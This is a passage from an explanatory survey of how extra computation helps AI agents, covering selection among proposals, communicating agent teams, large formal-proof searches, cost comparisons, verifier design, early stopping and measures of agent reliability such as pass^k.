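The last row shows how much the small model could gain from better selection among its own proposals. TMAX-9B recovered only about a quarter of that 18-point gain when it compared its proposals in pairs, and almost none when it judged all eight together in a single prompt. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgements per turn, which use about 126,000 output tokens per run, compared with 600 for the single prompt.

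Training improved the selector, but lookahead remained a weakness. Kang and colleagues had another model review the choices where the trained selector disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two-thirds of the choices that the reviewing model classified as clear mistakes came from misjudging what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment.

Self-selection also helped a much larger model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, which improved from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by comparing its own proposals. This result is the best available answer to the objection about strong selectors, because no second model was involved. But on a small set of feature-writing tasks, the 27-billion-parameter TMAX model solved 17.4% with or without self-selection.

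Turn-level selection can also supply better candidates for best-of-n. When TMAX-9B picked the best of three of its own finished runs, it solved 55.1% of the tasks. It solved 61.2% when it also selected its actions during those runs, and 66.3% when the trained action selector did so instead. Without action selection, picking the best of seven runs solved only 59.2%.

Selecting actions raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score from 38.8% to 41.5%, but selecting among three finished runs lowered it to 34.7%. This may be because an agent can often recover from a poor action on a later turn, whereas a wrong choice among finished runs is final.

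### Agents that share discoveries

Turn-level selection improves a single run, but it doesn't let agents in separate runs use each other's discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange results while they work. All the agents run the same model and receive the same task, with no leader or assigned roles. They share a folder with a message log, a record of scores and a list of approaches already taken. Each agent must claim its own approach. It may adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it should keep some variation.

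#### Why sharing can beat independent runs

Suppose a task has three stages and two agents would need these times to complete them:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 hour | 5 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Agent B | 4 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| Sharing after each stage | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |

Working separately, the faster agent needs eight hours. If each agent can continue from the other's result, they need four. In general, with X_ij as the time that agent i needs for stage j,

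T_independent = min_i Σ_j X_ij and T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij.

The team's time is never longer in this model, and for a task with only one stage the two are equal. The model assumes that agents can tell when a stage is complete and that sharing adds no overhead. It also assumes that the agents keep searching in different ways after sharing; five agents that all copy one approach search like a single agent.

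#### Results on unfamiliar games

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games with six to ten levels each. The games have no instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so Park and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had room to improve.

A game counted as solved if any agent cleared every level. Three communicating agents solved 4.6% of the games on average, compared with 1.4% for three independent agents, and it took 13 independent agents, or 4.3 times as many, to match them. Five communicating agents solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for five independent agents, and it took 33 independent agents, or 6.6 times as many, to match them.

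Two of the 25 games, FT09 and LP85, account for most of the gain. Five communicating agents always solved FT09, while at least one of five independent agents solved it 40% of the time. On LP85, the team succeeded in 65% of attempts, while none of 64 independent agents did. The team of five never succeeded on 21 games.

The figure of 33 depends on very few successes. The published success rates imply that the 64 independent runs produced six successes on FT09 and one each on two other games. If either of those single successes had been a failure, matching the team would have taken all 64 runs. The evidence that communication helped on these games is much stronger than the evidence for the exact ratio.

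By the end, the teams had used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But the larger independent pools needed to match them would have used 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams did. On LP85, a single agent given the combined budget of five agents did not reach the team's result. At every level past the early ones, it succeeded in at most 10% of its attempts.

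#### How one agent's failed idea became another's solution

The clearest example of shared discovery comes from a packing problem, in which agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. The best of 20 teams of three agents scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 independent runs that used the same total agent time.

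In that team, the first agent noticed that placing every piece as low as possible left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. It proposed choosing positions where a piece touches as many others as possible, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. The second agent read the message, wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code, and then tested every orientation of each piece, and the score passed 0.90. The third agent also counted contact with the walls of the box, which led to the final result. Selecting among finished runs would have discarded the first agent's idea along with its poor program.

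#### When independent runs do better

Coordination hurts performance at first. On the games, independent agents led until each had written roughly 400,000 tokens. Five agents sharing the budget of one did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. In a four-day contest to compress an image classifier, the team trailed the independent agents for about an hour before overtaking them.

Agents also need a reliable sign of progress for communication to help. The games show when a level is complete, and the packing program receives a score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents only partial checks, and communication was less useful there. A single run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 52.5% of the tasks. Two communicating agents solved 60.7%, but at least one of two independent runs succeeded on 62.4%.

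Park and colleagues present this as a case where independent agents did at least as well. But the independent agents' 62.4% is coverage, which assumes an oracle that always picks the better run, while the team delivers one finished result. To equal the team, a real selector would need to recover 83% of the possible gain from the two independent runs, a higher share than any of the coding selectors discussed earlier achieved. Communicating may therefore have been the better choice for a user who needs one answer. However, the team fell short of coverage by less than two tasks, in only a few trials, so the comparison can't establish which approach is better.

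Some of the team's advantage may also come from the rule that each agent must claim a different approach. A useful test would be to give independent agents different approaches at the start but no way to share results.

### Large searches with exact checking

A proof checker gives agents the reliable sign of progress that Terminal-Bench lacks, and it can check a proof piece by piece. Suppose a theorem needs 60 intermediate results, and an agent proves each correctly with probability 0.9. An agent that attempts all 60 without checking succeeds 0.18% of the time. If 1,000 agents do this independently, they make 60,000 attempts in total and have an 83% chance of producing at least one complete proof. If the checker examines each result separately and agents retry only the failures, they need about 67 attempts on average to complete the proof.

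#### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens.

Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records the dependencies between theorems so that an agent can find an unproved statement that is ready to work on. A researcher also occasionally told them what to prioritize.

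*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a November run in which 1,000 agents based on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 repeated the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The run used a third as many output tokens as the earlier effort, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

The 1,000 agents mostly divided the work rather than all attempting the same proof. They received 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones. One lead agent split up the work and assigned it to 999 helpers, who used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. Parallel attempts mattered only within the parts, where an agent could keep trying until Lean accepted its proof. A grader checked each submission before other agents relied on it, so one agent's mistake did not spread.

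The two runs don't measure the effect of adding agents, because the second had a newer model and a head start. Besides the milestones, its agents had the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results that the first project had already proved. The mathematics was also already known. Otherwise, a team would have to discover the right milestones before dividing them up.

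#### The Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a version in Lean, that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had long asked whether this could happen, and the agents had no published proof to follow. About 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours, and formal verification took another 17, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

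Park and colleagues group this search with systems whose agents decide for themselves what to explore and when to communicate. It therefore combines parallel exploration with shared work, unlike best-of-10,000 and the Fermat project's fixed list of statements. The formal check came after the search, so the agents did not use it to choose which ideas to pursue.

It's also unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because a single success with 10,000 agents doesn't show what 100 would have achieved with more time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

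### Do more agents make a system more capable?

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that more agents mainly add speed. They solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Without better ways to divide up a problem, Naam sees little reason to expect repeated breakthroughs, even from billions of copies of today's models.

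The coverage curves for independent runs support this view, since each further gain usually takes many times more runs than the last. The Fermat project also supports it, having turned a known proof into a checkable one and then done it again in about a ninth of the time.

The results from communicating teams are harder to fit into Naam's argument. Five agents regularly solved a game that 64 separate attempts never did, which is a gain in ability as well as speed. But this evidence comes from teams of three and five. Park and colleagues expect that returns may diminish in larger teams, and most of the games remained unsolved by any team. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a very large group can solve a famous open problem, but not how fast returns diminish, because there is no comparison between group sizes. Naam accepts that experimental data are scarce and that new evidence could change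 the conclusion.

### When only a laboratory can check the result

The mathematical projects could grow so large because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a large search without that advantage, which OpenAI ran with Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI. Scientists had switched off 1,947 disease-related genes in mouse brains, one at a time, and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. Nearly 2,000 agents analysed the results in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026).

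There were about as many agents as genes, so this too looks like division of labour. The agents proposed biological explanations for their findings, which only new experiments can confirm. No checker can reject the wrong explanations overnight, so running more agents produces more leads without showing which are true. Laboratories can test only some of them. If scientists start with the one that looks most convincing among thousands, it is likely to be overrated for the same reason as the highest-scoring of many runs.

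## What the extra computation costs and when it pays

Five runs and a judge may solve more tasks than one run, but a single run of a more expensive model may solve as many for less money. Kapoor and others argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that evaluations reward needlessly complex agents when they ignore cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on that paper and recommends comparing any elaborate system with a direct call to the model and with simple retries, and reporting accuracy and cost together.

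### The parts of the bill

Delivering a result takes generator and verifier tokens, machine time for the agent's environment and tests, waiting time, and often a person's time to review it. *Scrouting* (2026), a study of how to choose among models for coding tasks, measures the total computing cost per solved task. It counts a saving only if the cheaper system solves as many tasks as the best single model.

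An agent reads far more tokens than it writes because the model receives the whole record of the run again at every turn. Providers make this cheaper with *caching*. They store their processing of text the model has already read and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. OpenAI's rate card for business customers lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 50 credits per million input tokens, 2.5 credits per million cached input tokens, and 250 credits per million output tokens.

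Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and lasts 40 turns. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the model. In total, the model reads 1.96 million tokens and writes 20,000. At these rates, the run costs 103 credits without caching and about 14 with it.

Five parallel runs still cost about 70 credits, because caching only covers text that is identical from the beginning, and separate runs share only their opening instructions. Caching those instructions saves less than 2 of the 70 credits. Caching helps turn-level selection more, because all the proposals at a turn follow the same record. An extra proposal at every turn of this run would add about 10 credits, compared with 14 for an extra run, although a selector would also have to read the record.

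Judging candidates can cost more than generating them. The finished record is 90,000 tokens long, so reading it once with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost 4.5 credits. Comparing every pair among five runs takes ten comparisons of two records each, which would cost 90 credits, more than the runs themselves. Using GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, for the same comparisons would cost 4.5 credits in total.

For developers who run models on their own machines, the cost of a run depends on how it is calculated. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned each 12-hour agent an equal share of the cost of the GPUs that served it, which came to $18.16 per run for most tasks. At list prices for tokens, such a run would have cost between $4 and $29.

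Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the total cost, because each attempt still uses the same tokens and machine time. The wait also includes the time tools take, as *Timely Machine* (2026) points out, so a faster model doesn't shorten a ten-minute test suite. If the system compares all the candidates at the end, it has to wait for the slowest.

### A worked example

Suppose each agent run uses 1 unit of computation and each check uses 0.2. Suppose also that the agent produces a correct candidate half the time, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts half of all candidates, and 90% of those it accepts are correct.

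Five parallel runs with checks use 5 × 1.2 = 6 units of computation. If the system makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first accepted candidate, it needs two attempts on average, or 2.4 units. In the table, the parallel system delivers any accepted candidate, or nothing if the verifier rejects all five.

| Method | Average cost | Correct | Wrong | Nothing delivered | Cost per correct result | The same, with review |
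|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no check | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 42.0 |
| Five runs at once | 6.0 | 87% | 10% | 3% | 6.9 | 29.1 |
| One at a time, at most five | 2.3 | 87% | 10% | 3% | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| One at a time, no limit | 2.4 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2.7 | 24.9 |

Making up to five attempts in turn, stopping when one passes, gives the same results as making five at once, with less than half the computation. But the wait is longer, averaging about two runs and sometimes reaching five. The parallel system can also cancel unfinished runs once one passes, or use a better rule to choose among several accepted candidates.

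A single unchecked run is the cheapest way to get a correct result if nobody reviews the results and wrong ones do no harm. The last column adds a review of every delivered result, at a cost of 20 runs per review. That cost is realistic for code, because ten minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour costs $10, while *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports average costs of $0.10 to $0.55 per run for four coding agents. In this example, checking saves money when a review costs more than three-quarters of a run.

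Once review makes up most of the cost, a better check is also worth paying for. If doubling the cost of the check to 0.4 reduced wrong acceptances from 10% to 2%, a correct result would cost 23.6 instead of 24.9, because people would review fewer wrong results.

The figures assume every task is equally hard. On tasks the agent can't solve, limiting the number of tries prevents wrong deliveries and saves money. Such a task costs 4.9 on average with a limit of five tries, and 12 with no limit.

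### Spending the money on a stronger model

Snell and others found in 2024 that a smaller model with extra computation could match a much larger one on problems the smaller model already solved some of the time. They worked mainly on mathematics and compared amounts of computation rather than prices. Few studies compare these options on agent tasks at equal cost.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the dollar cost of every call, including calls to the judge. They compared five low-cost models, each given extra computation, with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most accurate of the five in all four areas. In mathematics and programming, its judge chose among three answers.

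| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, several candidates and a judge | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 95.0%, $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | 99.0%, $0.013 | 96.0%, $0.077 | 93.0%, $0.028 |
| App workflows (160) | 48.8%, $0.020 | 50.6%, $0.026 | 92.5%, $0.097 |
| Terminal tasks (30) | 10.0%, $0.307 | 10.0%, $0.438 | 43.3%, $1.930 |

In mathematics, selection added ten points to Flash's score, but Opus was still more accurate and cheaper. In programming, one attempt by Flash was already close to perfect, so extra candidates only added cost. Opus's programming score rises to 99% once a missing library is installed. These cost comparisons use DeepSeek's peak prices. At the off-peak rate, which is about half as much, Flash with a judge is cheaper than Opus in mathematics but less accurate.

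On the two kinds of agent task, Flash wrote several plans, chose one and carried out only that one. The study therefore doesn't test selection among finished runs, but we can use its prices to estimate how well such selection would have to work. Four Flash runs on a workflow cost $0.08, which leaves less than two cents for choosing among them before the total reaches Opus's price. Even if Flash were equally likely to succeed on every workflow, which is the best case, only 93% of workflows would have a successful run among the four. Six Flash runs on a terminal task cost slightly less than one Opus run, and would include a success on at most 47% of tasks. Flash could match Opus only if its chance of success were nearly the same on every task and the selection were nearly perfect. Off-peak prices would make this easier by allowing twice as many runs for the same money.

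A selection system should also do better than *blind mixing*, the baseline in *Scrouting*, which randomly sends some tasks to a cheap model and the rest to a strong one. Of the four coding agents mentioned above, the cheapest solved 65.7% of 300 tasks at $0.102 each, and the most accurate solved 76.7% at $0.520. A third agent solved 72.7% at $0.365. Randomly mixing the first two would solve 72.6% at the same cost, so the third agent offers almost no advantage over mixing.

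Five runs of the cheapest agent cost about as much as one run of the best. Even if the checks were free, selecting among those five runs would have to add 11 points to match the best agent's score. GPT-5.4 nano, which started from a similar score on SWE-bench Verified, gained 12 points of coverage from eight runs. If the cheapest agent behaved similarly, its selector would have to recover over 90% of the possible gain.

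#### Where cheap agents win

Cheap agents are more likely to succeed when a program can score every attempt exactly. Wang and colleagues gave agents 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up GPU programs, formalising mathematics and locating the source of groundwater pollution. The agents could submit repeatedly and see their scores, so the system could always find the best submission.

Wang and colleagues ran groups of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents that shared a message board, and their system kept the best group's result. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol runs, these groups did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. On the formalisation task, eight groups scored 52.0 out of 100, compared with 47.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More runs of GPT-5.6 Sol added little because its scores varied little. Pricing Qwen by tokens instead of GPU time raised the number of wins or ties from four to six. The comparison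 used an upper estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol's caching charges, which slightly favours Qwen.

#### Starting with the cheap model

A developer can also try a smaller model first and use the strong one only when needed. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) gave each issue first to GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters). If it failed or ran out of time, GLM-4.7 (355 billion) started again from the original code. On 466 issues from SWE-bench Verified, this used 16.4% less GPU time than GLM-4.7 alone while solving at least as many issues.

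Using human difficulty ratings to choose the model for each issue would have saved only slightly more, 17.9%. The time limit works well because the issues the small model can solve are usually the ones it finishes quickly. But it can't catch a wrong patch that arrives early, so in ordinary use the system would still need a way to check patches. Some users would also wait longer, because the second model starts only after the first has stopped. Zhou and colleagues simulated the method from recorded runs, with one run per model on each issue.

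### More attempts or better attempts

Longer reasoning is the simplest way to use more computation on one attempt. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports the cost of running GPT-5.4 on 80 terminal tasks at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost of each additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | $19.11 | – |
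| Medium | 40 | $27.36 | $1.65 |
| High | 43 | $37.88 | $3.51 |

Two low-effort runs cost about as much as one high-effort run. The high-effort run solved 43 tasks and the first low-effort run solved 35, so a second low-effort run and a selector would together have to add eight to match it. More effort doesn't always help, though. In an evaluation by Kapoor and others that Yang and colleagues cite, it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

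#### Long sessions and fresh starts

Giving the agent more time also stops helping eventually, as in General AgentBench, where performance levelled off in longer single runs. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, classifying the nodes of a network, agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two independent six-hour runs, which together also used twelve agent-hours, averaged 57.6.

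Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a way to measure when a fresh start becomes more useful than continuing. Suppose one system makes n independent attempts and another makes m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first system wins with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, familiar from chess ratings, this is a lead of

400 · log₁₀(n/m),

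so ten times as many attempts always gain 400 points, whatever the task. An agent that gains more than this from ten times as many tokens is making better use of them than fresh starts would.

Liu and colleagues tested four agents on 14 tasks with continuous scores, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. At first, several agents improved faster than independent attempts would have, but by the largest budgets, all four had a lower overall rate of improvement than independent attempts would have had, possibly because an agent commits to an approach early and then only refines it.

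On a packing problem, Kimi K2.7 fell below the line at 38 million tokens. With a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to getting the better result 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The study's rule for choosing the number of sessions is to divide the budget by the crossing point, here 38 million tokens, and round down. This gives two sessions, but Liu and colleagues report that the rule predicts three, so the experiment supports using an intermediate number of sessions more than it supports the exact rule. The study also counts cached tokens in full, so equal token budgets may not cost the same.

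#### Revision

Revising a single answer gave mixed results. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, one round of criticism and revision raised Flash from 46 to 48 correct answers out of 60, at $0.096 per problem. Choosing among three answers instead gave 52 correct, at $0.176 per problem. On app workflows, where the model reviewed its work after every two turns, successes fell from 78 to 55 out of 160 and the cost rose by half.

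An outside checker gives the agent new information, but the extra work takes a lot of computation. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired rule violations in code, with or without a checker's findings.

| Model | Cost without the checker | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Fable 5.1 | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Even with the checker, Sonnet cost less than a fifth as much as Fable alone. Haiku is nominally the smaller model, but it cost more than Sonnet and took an average of 43 steps instead of 12. Price per token is therefore a poor guide to what a task will cost.

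#### Teams

Money can also go into making each candidate a team effort. On Wang and colleagues' 12 tasks, the best of ten Qwen teams, with ten agents each, scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 separate agents. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N candidates is

μ + σ · a_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.51 for 100 draws and 1.54 for ten. In the network task, separate agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92.1. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Having only a tenth as many candidates mattered less than the higher average.

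The formula predicted the better method on nine of the 12 tasks. But team members used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, so a team can cost more than the same number of separate agents. Each task had only ten or eleven team runs, which makes the best team's score uncertain.

Teams of agents that divide up the work may not be worth their cost. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent that built software repositories with helpers running the same model scored 2.9 points higher than a single agent (95% confidence interval −3.3 to +8.4), but cost 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent scored higher.

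### More candidates or more checking

The computing budget also has to cover checking the candidates. Singhi and others, in *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), counted generation and verification against the same budget, which most earlier comparisons had not done.

A *generative* verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which can take as much computation as generating another answer. A *discriminative* verifier, like the judge in R2E-Gym, scores the answer directly. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier. It performed poorly alone, so they combined it with voting: they added up the scores of candidates with the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. For example, if two candidates with the answer 42 score 0.6 and 0.5, their total of 1.1 beats a single candidate with the answer 17 and a score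 of 0.9.

On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this combination outperformed a generative verifier given the same computation, for budgets up to about 22.5 minutes on one H100 GPU. In most conditions Montgomery and colleagues tested, generating more answers helped more than spending the same computation on verification.

Adding votes can hurt when the scores are already good. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that adding votes lowered the accuracy of a stronger scoring model on every set of mathematics problems they tried. In one case, a simpler scorer ranked the only correct answer of 16 first, but voting led to a wrong answer being selected.

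Paying for a model to judge candidates can be a waste of money when good evidence is available without another model call. Yang and colleagues compared selection rules on 500 programming attempts, each with up to three candidate programs. At least one program was correct in 457 attempts. A judging model delivered a correct program in 376. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests from the problem statement succeeded in 453 and cost 12–49% less, depending on the model. Many of the judge's failures occurred because it returned no usable choice. Delivering the first available program in those cases would have raised its total to 437 at no extra model cost.

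The problems already included those tests. In R2E-Gym, an agent had to write the tests, and extra testing runs still helped more than extra coding runs.

A better voting rule can also reduce the number of agent runs needed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a rule for search agents that compares the text each agent wrote with the documents it had found. With four runs, the rule was right on 65.9% of questions, about the same as an existing method with eight runs (65.7%). The rule needs no further model calls and takes a fraction of a millisecond per run.

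### Stopping early

A system can save money by stopping once another candidate is unlikely to change the result. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, developed a rule for majority voting. After each answer, the software estimates P, the probability that the current leader really is the model's most common answer. It then calculates

s · P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers seen so far. Sampling stops when this value, an approximate Bayes factor, reaches a chosen threshold or when the system reaches its maximum number of answers. With two different answers and P = 0.95, for example, the value is 38.

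In one test with mathematics problems, the method matched the accuracy of a fixed ten answers with an average of three, and that of a fixed 100 with an average of about ten. It saved a smaller proportion of tokens than of answers, because it stops soonest on easy problems, which already have short answers. It also samples one answer at a time, so it saves computation but takes longer than generating all the answers at once.

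Kim and colleagues' Multi-Sequence Verifier can stop parallel attempts before they finish. Whenever a model writes "Wait" in its reasoning, the system prompts it for its current answer. A small neural network then uses the model's internal representations of all the answers to estimate the probability that each is correct. Once one estimate passes a threshold, the system returns that answer and stops the other attempts.

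With 64 parallel attempts at mathematics problems, a network that judges the answers took less than half the time to match the best accuracy of verifiers that score each answer separately. On one of the benchmarks, it also used less than half the tokens. The network takes about 0.006 seconds to judge 16 answers, while a generative verifier that compares them in writing takes around 130 seconds.

Both methods were tested on short questions, and agent runs would be harder to stop early. A verifier can't easily score a half-written patch, and patches rarely match closely enough for a vote. The Multi-Sequence Verifier also needs access to the model's internal states. For coding agents, the simplest way to stop early is to end the other runs once a candidate passes a trusted set of tests.

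### Commercial prices

OpenAI sells more computation per request in several forms. Its rate card lists a ChatGPT message at 10 credits for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The card has no description of how Pro uses the extra computation, so the fivefold price isn't evidence that it makes five attempts.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the Ultra setting uses maximum reasoning and may start additional agents. The customer pays for the tokens that all of them use. OpenAI doesn't give a fixed number of agents or specify whether they make competing attempts or divide the work.

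Customers can also pay for speed without buying more attempts. Fast mode costs twice the standard rate in credits, and Ultrafast, available for two models, costs six times as much. A user who wants one result sooner may do better with Fast mode than with several parallel runs.

OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task with GPT-6.1 Sol uses 2 to 15 credits, so five attempts would use 10 to 75, not counting any used to choose among them. It also estimates average spending on Codex at about $100 to $200 per developer per month. Making five attempts at every task would raise this to roughly $500 to $1,000.

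## Whether selection makes an agent fail less often in use

Most of the gains reported so far are in average score. People who rely on an agent may also want it to give the same result whenever it gets the same task, and to avoid rare failures that do serious harm. Selection can achieve one of these three goals without the others. Suppose an airline's agent handles 800 of 1,000 refund requests correctly and pays a large sum to the wrong customer in two of the others. Choosing among several candidates might raise the 800 to 900 but still let both wrong payments through, because the selector doesn't detect the errors.

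| Goal | Measurements | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solve more tasks | pass@1, accuracy after selection | Whether the same tasks succeed each time |
| Give the same result each time | pass^k, agreement between repeated runs | How bad the failures are |
| Avoid rare harmful failures | Frequency and severity of broken rules | Harms that nobody listed in advance |

Benchmarks are usually too small to measure how often an agent does rare but serious harm. If an agent does serious harm in one run in 1,000, a benchmark that runs each of 89 tasks four times has a 70% chance of showing no case. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without serious harm.

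### How often agents repeat a success

When Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of their retail customer-service tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all eight runs. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 2% in all eight. The agent therefore solved some tasks nearly every time, and much of its average score came from tasks it solved only sometimes.

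Coding agents in 2026 show the same gap. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on a single run (pass@1) and 52.9% at least once in five runs, but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Its pass^5 was less than half its pass@1, compared with about three-quarters for the stronger Devstral-2.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, the newest from May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut down to 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent made five runs per task. The researchers measured outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

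(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded by coin toss on every task would still score 0.2 on average.

Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

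This measure scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success, so using it to evaluate selection can mislead. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote among five runs lowers the chance of a correct answer to 32% but raises the question's consistency from 0.04 to 0.13. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

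Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring consistency separately from accuracy unless an agent never fails, because two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may always fail on the same tasks, which users can learn to avoid, while the other may fail unpredictably. Selection mostly helps the second kind of agent, because when an agent fails a task on every run, there is no correct candidate to select.

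### Repeating the whole process

To find out whether selection makes a system consistent, researchers have to repeatedly generate a new pool of candidates for the same task, select from it, and count how often all the selected candidates are correct. Few such measurements appear to have been published.

An ordinary selection score can't show how consistently an agent would succeed over repeated uses. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Sun and colleagues used, all five runs passed on 50 of the 89 tasks, so pass^5 without selection was 56%. Their verifier chose a passing run on up to 80 tasks, including 30 of the 36 where only some runs had passed, but it chose only once per task, from one fixed pool. If repeating the whole process always led to success on those 30 tasks and failure on the other six, four repetitions would all succeed on 80 tasks. If each repetition instead had a five-in-six chance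 of success on each of the 36, all four would succeed on only about 67 tasks, even with no failures on the 50 easier ones.

The turn-level experiments by Bhandari and colleagues come closest to testing this. The whole system attempted each task four times, and its pass^4 (the share of tasks solved on all four attempts) was higher with selection than without. However, the selectors were stronger than the agents they guided, so the result may not hold for a model that selects among its own proposals.

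Researchers who already have many runs per task could measure consistency without new runs. For example, they could split twenty recorded runs of each task into four separate pools of five and apply the selector to each pool. The share of tasks for which all four selected runs are correct would estimate the pass^4 of a best-of-five system.

### When more samples do not steady an agent

Repeated sampling removes chance variation between answers, but it can't remove a poor tendency that most samples share. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, using the Beer Game, a classic business-school simulation. Four agents act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every agent decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Unsold stock and late deliveries cost money,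 and orders take weeks to arrive.

The agents did well on average. In the best set-up, a small Qwen model with shared data and limits on orders, costs were up to 80% lower than student teams' costs. But with many earlier models, total costs varied between identical games by 13% to 46% of the mean. A slightly different order in one week changes the stock and backlog that every agent faces later, so small differences grow over time and along the supply chain. The researchers call this the agent bullwhip.

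Repeated sampling did not eliminate the instability. If a model tends to order far too much when it runs out of stock, most of its samples will be too large, and combining them gives another excessive order. Further training with rewards based on the whole chain's costs did reduce extreme costs, and so did hard limits on what an agent could do, such as a fixed budget for its orders. A budget limits the damage from a bad decision even if nobody recognises the decision as bad, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgement.

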